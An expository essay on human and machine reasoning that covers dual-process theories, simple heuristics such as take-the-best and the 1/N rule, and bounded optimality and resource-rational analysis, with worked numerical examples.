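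Even people who give the wrong answer often seem to notice a problem. They are slower and less confident when the description suggests a boxer but there are five boxers and 995 technicians than when the numbers are reversed and both clues point to a boxer. Not every study has found this, and people may be responding to something cruder than logic, such as superficial features that tend to go with validity in some arguments.

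These experiments are strong evidence that correct answers to such problems don't usually begin with a wrong intuition. Some people do correct themselves, so reflection isn't useless. About half of the participants were wrong both times, so the experiments don't show that most people have the right intuition. Many people stick to ten cents even after seeing simple arithmetic that contradicts it.

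### What makes people stop and think?

De Neys thinks default-interventionist theories also have a logical problem. Suppose only Type 2 reasoning can produce the answer "five cents", and people start Type 2 reasoning when they notice that "ten cents" conflicts with that answer. They would then need to have the answer before they started the reasoning that produces it.

Some theorists have suggested that a low-effort form of Type 2 reasoning checks for conflicts. De Neys replies that if this reasoning can find "five cents", the answer didn't require demanding thought, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with "ten cents". He raises the same objection to a separate third system that compares the other two.

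In his own model, people become uncertain when competing intuitions are about equally strong. Let I₁ and I₂ be the strengths of two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

When U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If "ten cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "five cents" has a strength of 0.3, U is 0.5 and the person says "ten cents", with some doubt. If "five cents" instead has a strength of 0.7, U is 0.9 and the person deliberates. Deliberation then changes the strengths. If it lowers "ten cents" to 0.3, U falls to 0.6, and the person stops deliberating and answers "five cents". Someone with no intuition has a U of 1, and so has to deliberate.

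De Neys suggests that the right intuition usually comes from practice. A child works out three times ten by adding, while an adult just knows the answer. The writer of the forum post is slow to solve the bat-and-ball problem but finds two other questions in Frederick's quiz easy after long practice with ratios and exponential growth. De Neys admits there is still little direct evidence for this explanation, although some training studies are promising.

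He also admits that his formula is probably too simple. Under it, two very weak intuitions leave a person as uncertain as two very strong ones, which seems wrong. One remedy he suggests is to multiply U by both strengths. But then U would be zero whenever a person had only one intuition or none, so someone facing a completely new problem would never start to think. The formula would need a separate rule for such cases.

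De Neys's argument against the older theories is also less decisive than it looks. In his own model, a single weak intuition is enough to start deliberation, even if no other intuition competes with it. A default-interventionist can say the same, and Evans and Stanovich do hold that people are more likely to reconsider an answer that doesn't feel right. A person may also check sums out of habit. The older theories can't easily explain why someone with one strong, wrong intuition would doubt it, as people in the experiments seem to.

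Other psychologists think De Neys should have gone further. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to distinguish two processes. De Neys regards that as a separate question, and says that his proposals apply whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, keeps the distinction but proposes that System 1 produces and sustains deliberation as well as starting it. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects to the experiments, arguing that when one process interferes with another, we learn little about what the second could do by itself. People who say "boxer" might have good intuitions about base rates when no stereotype interferes.

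Economists have meanwhile tried to measure how much each kind of thinking contributes to people's choices. In the model of Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, the deliberate system decides with probability α and always picks the best option. Otherwise the automatic system picks an option at random, with a probability proportional to its attractiveness, w:

P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of w over all options) + α × [1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0]

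Suppose "ten cents" is four times as attractive as "five cents" and α is 0.3. The probability of "five cents" is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, close to the share of online workers who gave that answer. But people who never deliberated would answer "five cents" just as often if it were only a little less attractive than "ten cents", so one problem is not enough to measure deliberation. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if the model is true, a person's choices from every set of two or three options are enough to work out α, the attractiveness of each option and which options the person really prefers.

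Their model fitted data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models did. This is only weak evidence for two kinds of thinking because, as Masatlioglu and Vu point out, the same formula could describe someone who remembers the best option with probability α and otherwise picks at random. We also can't tell from the formula whether the two systems work in turn or in parallel, since α covers both cases.

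### Intuition can be right and reflection wrong

Evans and Stanovich argue that only a whole person can be rational or irrational. Face recognition, for example, can be efficient or inefficient, but it makes no sense to call it irrational. Many people nonetheless take Type 1 to mean irrational and Type 2 to mean rational, which Evans and Stanovich call perhaps the most persistent fallacy about dual-process theories.

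How good an intuition is depends largely on where a person uses it. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it contains useful cues that the person has practiced with extensively, and if nobody is exploiting people who rely on those cues. A supermarket can be a hostile environment, because its managers arrange the shelves to take advantage of shoppers' quick reactions.

Reflection can also lead people astray. Some use it to justify an answer they have already chosen, as people did in Wason and Evans's experiment. Others carefully follow a bad argument, such as the argument that a run of heads must be followed by extra tails, which reaches a false conclusion through several explicit steps.

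Psychologists often design their problems so that the first answer that comes to mind breaks a norm, so Type 2 reasoning tends to help with them. Evans and Stanovich think this explains part of the quarrel between Kahneman and Tversky and the evolutionary psychologists. The common answer may come from a process that served our ancestors well, while a different answer better serves the person's goals now. Both sides could then be right about the origin of an error, but this explanation doesn't show that the experimenters chose the right norm.

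A person who says "ten cents" may be unable to do the sum or may not have bothered to check. Stanovich therefore divides Type 2 thinking into two levels. The first, which he calls the algorithmic mind, holds back an intuition and reasons about alternatives. Intelligence tests measure how well it can do this. The second, the reflective mind, consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, such as collecting evidence before reaching a conclusion. It determines whether the person tries to override the intuition. Psychologists call these habits thinking dispositions and measure them with questionnaires.

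Stanovich also uses this distinction to answer critics who say that thinking varies by degrees, from careless to careful, and doesn't come in two types. He agrees that people differ by degrees in how carefully they reflect, but says that these are differences within Type 2 thinking. An experiment published by Evans and his colleagues in 2010 supports the split between capacity and disposition. More intelligent people were better at keeping their beliefs out of their reasoning, but only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically. Similarly, most people who say that the ball costs ten cents could probably do the sum, so limited capacity, the Apologists' excuse, isn't a very convincing explanation of their mistake.

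## When does a simple rule beat a full calculation?

More calculation can make people's predictions worse when they have limited data. It does help with the bat-and-ball problem, where people who answer "ten cents" would find their mistake with a little more arithmetic.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the example of a doctor who must quickly decide whether a heart-attack patient is at high risk. She could put a long list of measurements into a statistical formula, or she could use a procedure with at most three yes-or-no questions, devised by the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If it hasn't, and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For older patients, the risk is high only if the heart is beating abnormally fast. This procedure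 ignores most of the available measurements, but it classified patients more accurately than some much more complex methods. It is simple for the doctor to use, though working out which questions to ask can take a lot of computing.

### Success instead of coherence

Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. They took the idea from Simon, but they use it to replace the usual standard of coherence, which requires a person's beliefs or preferences to fit together. Most of the experiments on human judgement tested for coherence. Todd and Gigerenzer instead judge a doctor by whether she classifies patients correctly, quickly and with little information, even if her judgements violate the laws of probability.

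By this standard, no method is rational everywhere, including the classical ones. Gigerenzer accepts Bayes's rule where the world is stable enough to estimate probabilities reliably from the past.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that simple rules need some coherence too. Many of them rank pieces of information from best to worst, and a person who ranked A above B, B above C and C above A wouldn't know where to start. Gigerenzer could accept this and still say coherence is worth having only when it helps.

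### How take-the-best works

The best-known of these rules is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested against several standard statistical procedures. It is for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The person uses cues, which are facts that tend to go with a higher score. Each cue has a validity:

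validity = correct answers from the cue / all pairs in which the cue gives an answer

A cue doesn't distinguish between two cities when both have the feature or both lack it. If a cue distinguishes between the cities in ten pairs and indicates the correct city in nine of them, its validity is 0.9.

A person using take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one on which the two cities differ. They choose the city that this cue favours, or guess if no cue separates the two.

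Here is an invented example with two German cities.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a football team in the top division | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hosts trade fairs | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Has a university | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Has an intercity railway station | 0.6 | No | Yes |

Both cities have a football team, so the person moves on to trade fairs. Only A hosts them, so the person chooses A without considering the university or the station. Someone who just counted the cues in favour of each city, a method called tallying, would choose B by three to two.

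The better answer depends on how well each cue predicts population. If the best weights for the four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, A scores 12 and B scores 11, so take-the-best gives the same answer as a full weighted sum. With these weights it always will, because each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. If the best weights are 4, 3, 2 and 2, A scores 7 and B scores 8, so take-the-best wrongly picks A.

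### A contest on 20 data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights. They used 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices, school drop-out rates and how long different mammals sleep. They fitted each method to part of the data, then tested it on both those cases and new ones. Todd and Gigerenzer report the average results.

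| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take the cues in random order and stop at the first that differs | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on known cases, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones, while that of each other method fell by four. Only the new cases matter to someone making a prediction. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking audiences to guess the result. Experienced decision theorists usually expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win.

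The margin was only three points, and the design may have helped the simple rules. The researchers turned every measurement into a yes or a no, depending on whether it was above or below the median, which discarded exact figures that regression could have used.

Regression is also a fairly simple method by modern standards. In 2003 Nick Chater and his colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods on the city-population problem. Take-the-best did as well or better when the methods had learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, and worse above that. But the test included cities the methods had already seen. When Henry Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size. Gigerenzer reports that in later contests his group found some data sets on which simple rules matched or beat powerful machine-learning methods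 such as random forests, which is a weaker result than winning on average.

### Dividing money equally

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose investments with the best balance between risk and expected return. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds instead of using his method. This equal split is known as the 1/N rule.

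Markowitz's method requires estimates of each investment's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of investments moves together. For 25 investments, that makes 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates, while the 1/N rule requires none.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with Markowitz's method and 13 other optimising models on seven sets of financial data. Each month, the models used the previous ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month. None of them was consistently better than 1/N. Of the 15 strategies, 1/N ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, the Sharpe ratio.

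Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to do better than 1/N with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that 1/N is still hard to beat.

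### Why less information can help

People had usually defended heuristics as a way to save effort at some cost in accuracy. These results are different, because the simple rules were more accurate even though the extra information was free. Gigerenzer and Brighton call such results less-is-more effects, and explain them with a standard formula from statistics. If we measure error by the square of the distance between prediction and outcome, then on average

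total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means the distance between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose the midday temperature in a town on 1 May averages 20 degrees, with a variance of 16 from year to year. A newcomer has records for only two years and wants to predict this year's temperature. She could use the average of the two records, which is unbiased but has a variance of 16/2 = 8. Or she could ignore the records and guess 18 degrees, the normal temperature in the next town. This guess is biased by 2 degrees but has no variance.

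| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two records | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Always say 18 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 |

The biased guess is better. The two methods would be equally good if she had four years of records. With eight years, the variance of the average would fall to 2 and its total error to 18, so the average would be better.

A more complicated method can fit known data better and still predict new data worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more bends they allowed in a curve, the closer it came to the 30 temperatures. But a curve with few bends best predicted the other days, because the more flexible curves also followed accidental ups and downs in the sample.

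Take-the-best keeps variance low by judging each cue separately. A more thorough method would find the best cue, then the one that works best on the pairs the first left undecided, and so on. After a few rounds, few pairs are left to learn from, so the ranking depends largely on luck. Gigerenzer and Brighton tried this version on the city problem. It predicted worse than ordinary take-the-best and about as well as the more complex methods.

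But the thorough version did better in an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated to each other and each one outweighed all the later ones together. This is surprising because take-the-best has no bias in such an environment. It did worse because it had more variance. A rule can therefore suit an environment perfectly and still do worse than one that is easier to learn from a small sample.

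### Ignoring information or giving it less weight?

Parpart, Jones and Love raised the most serious objection to less-is-more effects in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They argued that simple rules had beaten regression only because regression uses the data badly. To show this, they put simple rules and regression at opposite ends of a single scale.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights w that make its errors on known cases as small as possible. A variant called ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, and minimises

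(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink. Parpart and colleagues proved that the weights also become more equal if we already know which way each cue points. Choosing between two cities depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the method becomes tallying as θ grows without limit. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, and tallying corresponds to a prior so strong that no data could change it. A second model, which penalizes the connections between cues, leads to take-the-best in the same way.

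Parpart and colleagues tested the whole scale on the 20 data sets from 1999. Intermediate methods did best on every data set, whether they had learned from many examples or few. When the methods knew in advance which way each cue pointed, even regression without a penalty did better than tallying, so some of regression's earlier losses must have come from getting the direction of a cue wrong.

The temperature example shows why a compromise between the two methods does well. If the newcomer gives one third of the weight to her two records and two thirds to the guess of 18, her squared bias is about 1.8 and her variance about 0.9. Adding the noise brings the total error to 18.7, lower than for either method alone.

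This refutes the claim that it can be best to throw relevant information away, but not the claim that a simple rule often beats the usual alternative. The newcomer can't work out the ideal weight of one third without knowing how wrong her guess of 18 is. Parpart and colleagues found the best place on the scale by trying many and seeing how well each predicted. Someone who has to predict must choose beforehand, perhaps by setting aside some of the data as a test. Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate methods. If it can't, heuristics are easily computed approximations to something better, which is the view Gigerenzer and Brighton wanted to replace.

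### Who ranks the cues and chooses the rule?

Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues on average, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this count leaves out the work of calculating each cue's validity and ranking the cues beforehand. In one experiment, Ben Newell and David Shanks gave people four cues with validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69. After 60 practice trials, only three of the 16 participants looked up the cues in the right order.

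Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that 60 trials were too few, since people would need at least 100 just to tell the last two cues apart. That is a fair defence of the participants, but it also supports the critics' point that the order is hard to learn. People rarely get 100 chances to practise a decision. However, confusing two such similar cues would reduce accuracy only slightly, and even a random order was right 65 per cent of the time in the 1999 contest, compared with 71 per cent for take-the-best.

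A reasoner with several rules must also know which one to use, and it can't choose the rule that fits its environment if it can't tell what kind of environment it is in. Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest that people choose a rule based on what they can remember, what has worked before, and what they notice about the structure of the problem.

Rüdiger Pohl studied the recognition heuristic, which is to choose the option you have heard of. For Swiss cities, this gives the right answer 86 per cent of the time for judging which has more people, but only 51 per cent for judging which is farther from the town of Interlaken. Pohl found that 89 per cent of participants relied on recognition for population and 54 per cent for distance. People do seem to rely on the rule less when it works less well, at least when the difference is this obvious.

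It is less clear how often people use take-the-best. In another study by Newell and his colleagues, only a third of participants followed all of its steps at least 90 per cent of the time. Gigerenzer and Brighton consider that threshold arbitrary, and argue that researchers should instead test which of several rules best predicts each person's choices. When Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky did this, they concluded that the "vast majority" used take-the-best rather than a weighted sum. This dispute doesn't affect how well the rule predicts, but it matters for the defence of human rationality, because the rule's success supports that defence only if people use the rule.

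### When simple rules win and when they lose

Simple rules do best when data are scarce or noisy. Parpart and colleagues showed this with one of the 1999 data sets, where the task was to use ten cues to predict which of two houses sold for more. Take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression after learning from 20 pairs of houses, but worse after 100.

The best simple rule depends on the cues. Take-the-best works well when a few cues matter much more than the rest or when the cues largely repeat each other, because stopping early then loses little information. Tallying works well when the cues are about equally good and each adds new information.

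Change also usually favours simple rules, because old data become a poor guide and less useful data remain. The 1/N rule, for example, uses no past data that a change in the stock market could make outdated. Many shops treat customers as lost if they have bought nothing for nine months, and Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study in which this rule identified inactive customers better than a sophisticated statistical model. But a simple rule can also fail if the one cue it relies on stops working, as when a turkey trusts the farmer because he has always brought food, and he then kills it for Thanksgiving.

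Finally, a simple rule can fail when someone has designed the environment to mislead. House prices and the sleeping habits of mammals don't change to fool the person predicting them, so the 1999 contest didn't test simple rules against an opponent. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that accepting the default option is sensible when the people who set it share your values. The same habit is expensive when a website has preselected extra insurance. Advertisers can also exploit the recognition heuristic by making a poor product familiar. A seller who knows that a shopper, human or machine, checks only customer ratings just has to fake the ratings. A shopper who also checked the price, the returns policy and an independent review would be harder to deceive.

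## How much should a limited reasoner think before acting?

Looking beyond customer ratings makes a shopper harder to cheat, but a shopper who investigated every seller would never buy anything. At some point, another minute of checking is no longer worth the time. Stigler described this point for people searching for a better price, and a few years later other researchers applied the same idea to thinking.

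A chess program can't examine every continuation, so it has to choose which ones to examine. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), I. J. Good, a British statistician interested in computer chess, proposed in 1968 that a program should choose by how much each piece of analysis is likely to improve its move. In 1971 Good distinguished perfect, or Type I, rationality from Type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

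### The value of one more thought

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory in 1991. They defined the value of a computation as the expected value of the agent's best choice after the computation, minus the value of its best choice now, minus the cost of computing:

value of computation = E[value of best choice afterwards] − value of best choice now − cost

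The agent should carry out whichever computation has the highest value, and act once none has a value above zero. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that acts at once should take A. If it first works out what B is worth, it can take B when B is worth 14 and A otherwise, which gives it 12 on average. Thinking first is therefore worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 2.

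Removing uncertainty is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is equally likely to be worth 9.5 or 8.5. The agent will take A either way, so it gains nothing by finding out B's value. If B is instead equally likely to be worth 24 or −6, its average value is still 9, but finding out raises the agent's expected result from 10 to 17, because the agent can take B when it is worth 24 and A otherwise.

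Looking only one step ahead can be a mistake. Suppose A is worth 10 and B's value is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 6 or 2. B is worth 8 on average. If the agent checks one part and finds a 6, B's expected value rises only to 10, so a single check gives the agent no reason to prefer B. A second check can, because B is worth 12 if both parts are 6. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.1, the best policy is to check the first part and, if it is a 6, check the second. This yields 0.35 more on average than taking A at once.

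Hay and colleagues call the rule that looks one step ahead "myopic" and say that it often stops far too early. They also proved that it never continues thinking when the best policy would stop.

They also proved that the best policy takes, on average, no more thinking steps than the value of knowing everything divided by the penalty for each step. In the first example, knowing B's value is worth 2, so if each step carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should take at most 20 steps on average.

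In a particular case, however, it can be right to think for much longer. In one of their examples, an agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. It can run simulations of the second option, each of which slightly reduces its total utility. If 25 of the first 50 simulations succeed, the agent knows exactly as much about the options as it did at the start. If it was right to begin thinking, it is now right to continue, because the agent can't recover the utility it has already lost. A rational agent can therefore lose more utility by thinking about a decision than the decision was worth, though long runs of this sort are unlikely.

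The timing of a computation can matter as well as its length. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, considers AI systems that could start working on a request before the user has finished making it. An early start gives the system more time, but the rest of the request may make the work useless.

### Judging the program instead of the act

Good's definition seems to leave out the thinking needed to estimate the value of a thought. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) therefore proposed judging whole programs instead of single decisions, and they compared four standards.

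| Standard | What it requires | A chess program that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best action at every moment | Would play the best move without using any time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually reaching the choice that was best when deliberation began | Would find the best move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality (their reading of Good's Type II) | The best combination of thinking and action for each decision | Would do the most useful analysis within the time limit, and choose that analysis at no cost |
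| Bounded optimality | The program that performs best on a given machine | Would score at least as well as any other program the computer could run |

The definition of bounded optimality is

best program = the program l, among all those that can run on machine M, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs the program in those environments. The utility function is the designer's, and the program needn't contain one.

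Chess shows why it matters to consider only programs that can run on M. A program that followed every line of play to its end would choose the best move in every position, but it would run out of time in every game. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million, so at least one must have the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one it is, but some program always meets this restricted standard, even though none meets the standard of perfect rationality at chess.

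Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for a simpler task, in which a machine reads the postcodes on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several reading methods, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the arrival time of the next letter is known, the best program uses the most accurate method that will finish in time.

A machine that doesn't know how much time it has may do better to run a quick method first and then a slow one. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A quick method takes one second and is right 40 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. When the letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the best method it has finished.

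- With the quick method alone, it sorts 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent, of letters correctly.
- With the slow method alone, it sorts 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent, correctly.
- With the quick method and then the slow one, it sorts 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 56 per cent, correctly.

In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network when letters arrived at the ideal rate. The improvement needed no extra hardware. A similar argument may explain why people have both intuition and deliberation, since an agent that can be interrupted at any time benefits from having a quick answer ready.

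Even the best mail-sorting program will send some letters to the wrong bin. Under bounded optimality, these mistakes don't count against it as long as no other program would do better overall. Russell and Subramanian compare this with the move in ethics from judging single acts by their consequences to judging rules by theirs.

Which program counts as best depends on which environments the designer includes. The best sorter for typed addresses may fail on handwritten ones. Gigerenzer's ecological rationality also depends on the environment, but bounded optimality takes account of the machine as well and sets a definite penalty for delay.

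Finding the best program is usually infeasible for tasks much harder than sorting mail, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, given a computer faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well on sufficiently difficult problems as the best program does on the original computer.

### Are biases the result of saving effort?

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. The best heuristic for a person, on their account, is the one with the highest value of

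expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

What a person gives up by thinking depends on what else they could do with that time and attention. To explain a behaviour, a researcher describes the problem people are solving, lists the mental operations available and the time and attention each takes, and works out the best method given those demands. The researcher then compares this method with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

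Anchoring is one of their main examples. They suggest that people start with a guess and improve it through small adjustments. Each adjustment takes effort, and later ones help less, so it makes sense to stop before reaching the best answer.

For example, suppose a woman would estimate a percentage at 40 if she thought for long enough. She starts at 8, and each adjustment halves the remaining distance to 40. Suppose also that the effort of one adjustment is as bad for her as 6 points of error. The first two adjustments are worthwhile because they remove 16 and 8 points of error, but the third would remove only 4, so she stops at 32. If she had started at 72, she would have stopped at 48. Her answer depends on her starting point, as in Kahneman and Tversky's wheel of fortune experiment, even though she chose sensibly when to stop.

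This explanation predicts that if the penalty for mistakes doubles, the third adjustment is worth 8 and she should make it, which would reduce the gap between her two possible answers from 16 points to 8. It is less clear why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Perhaps people do so because the experimenter has just made them think about it, but that is an extra assumption.

The second result concerns how many possibilities a person should imagine before choosing. According to Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, people often seem to consider only one or a few. In one experiment, people predicted the baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times. The spread of answers also matched that of real baking times, as if each person had thought of one cake and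 given its baking time. Differences in what people knew about cakes could also have produced some of this spread. However, when the same person makes several guesses about a fact, the errors are partly independent, which supports the idea that people draw samples from what they know.

Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples, so one seems far too few. Vul and colleagues show why it may be enough. Imagine a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. Given everything she knows, the better choice has a probability p of being right. She imagines k possible states of the traffic, each drawn according to its probability, and takes the route that is faster in most of them. If q is the chance that most of her samples favour the better choice, she will be right with probability

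qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p. If p is 0.7, she is right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a guess and 70 per cent for a perfect reasoner.

The table extends this to a long series of decisions in which p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. A right choice earns one point and a wrong one loses one. Acting on each choice takes five seconds, and each sample takes one second.

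| Samples per decision | Right on average | Decisions in four minutes | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 40 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 30 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 24 | 10.3 |

A perfect reasoner would be right 75 per cent of the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Further samples improve each decision slightly but leave time for fewer decisions. Vul and colleagues found that, with these rewards, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If wrong answers carry no penalty and acting takes less than twice as long as drawing a sample, guessing without drawing a sample is best. The results were almost the same when the agent could stop as soon as its samples clearly favoured one option.

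The argument holds only when more decisions are waiting. A patient choosing whether to have an operation can't make up for a mistake with later decisions, and should think for much longer. The argument also depends on people drawing samples in the right proportions, which may be the hardest part. Someone who can imagine only plane crashes will get a crash in every sample. The result can therefore justify thinking briefly, but it doesn't show that people's quick answers rest on good information.

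The same approach can show that people think too much. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people earned points for correctly judging whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right. Participants gathered more evidence before answering than would have earned them the most points per second. In experiments on planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, and used the best strategy about 55 per cent of the time. These figures are more precise than calling people rational or irrational.

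### Who decides how to decide?

Radner's objection to optimal search also applies to thinking. An agent that calculates the value of each thought must decide how long to spend calculating, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging a program on everything it does, including planning its own thinking. A program that spends too long on this planning performs worse than one that spends less. The machine runs the program without having to justify each step with a further step. Someone still has to find the program, but a designer can reasonably spend a year on this if the program will then sort millions of letters. For people, Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the search for good heuristics. A person facing a decision can usually rely on an existing heuristic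 without working out which one is best.

This answer works only if good heuristics can be found, and finding the best way to think can be harder than solving the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities before morning. It knows exactly how much money each extra hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours available, one of the best plans is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, the company should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't just decide how to use one hour at a time.

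Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general version of this problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. Choosing which of several options to evaluate is at least as hard, even when each evaluation is simple. These results concern machines, but theories of the mind face similar ones. As Vul and colleagues report, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that Bayesian reasoning about realistic problems is intractable, and that even adequate approximations can take too much computation. Evolution and learning are also searches, so leaving a problem to natural selection doesn't make it easy.

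These proofs count strongly against the claim that people always think in the best possible way, but much less against the claim that they think fairly well. A problem can be NP-complete because of a few hard cases, even if most cases that come up are easy. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the newspaper company's problem is easy if each extra hour in a city saves less than the hour before. Many methods don't meet this condition because they need setup time before they produce any improvement. Lieder and Griffiths accept that evolution and learning have limits, and don't expect people's heuristics to be perfect. They suggest that people may also need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

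Agents can also learn when to stop thinking. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) developed a method that estimates the value of a computation from quantities that are easier to calculate, such as the value of one more step and the value of knowing everything. The first is usually too low and the second too high, so the method learns from practice how much weight to give each. It came close to the best possible performance on problems about when to stop, which option to think about and how to plan. In a simulated emergency, it was still useful after accounting for the time spent on metareasoning. Researchers can confirm that a method is close to the best only when they can calculate the best possible performance, so these tests provide less evidence about very large problems.

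Russell and Subramanian had already proved that learning can work for programs like the mail sorter. Suppose each reading method the machine learns is within 2 percentage points of the best possible method of that speed, and the machine estimates each method's accuracy to within 1 point. The program it builds from these methods will then be at most 4 points worse than the best program (2 + 2 × 1).

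Some evidence suggests that people learn in a similar way. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model in which people learn from experience which way of thinking suits each kind of problem. In another model, the feeling of knowing a forgotten name helps a person decide how long to search for it. Consulting this feeling takes almost no effort, so it can substitute for calculating the value of another minute's search. Researchers have also trained language models on the principle, for example in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024).

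### Can the costs make anything look optimal?

Like Stigler's theory of search, resource-rational analysis can fit any behaviour if researchers set the penalty for searching or thinking after they observe the behaviour. In the first example, taking A without investigating B is optimal if the penalty for thinking is more than 2, and investigating B is optimal if the penalty is less.

Lieder and Griffiths call their own advice to revise assumptions about mental limits in light of the data "a double-edged sword", because careless revision could make irrational behaviour look sensible. They recommend measuring the limits separately, for example by testing people's working memory or how fast they think, but admit that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behaviour they want to explain.

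Which mental operations a person can perform matters as much as how much effort they take. The woman who stops at 32 has covered three quarters of the distance from her starting point to her best answer. If she knew this about herself, she could increase her total adjustment by a third and reach 40 with hardly any more effort. Her anchoring is optimal only if she can't make this correction, and a researcher would need evidence that she can't.

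Lieder and Griffiths offer another explanation for foolish beliefs about subjects such as astronomy, which is that such beliefs rarely affect important decisions, so it can be resource-rational to spend very little effort on them. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers specify in advance which beliefs are important.

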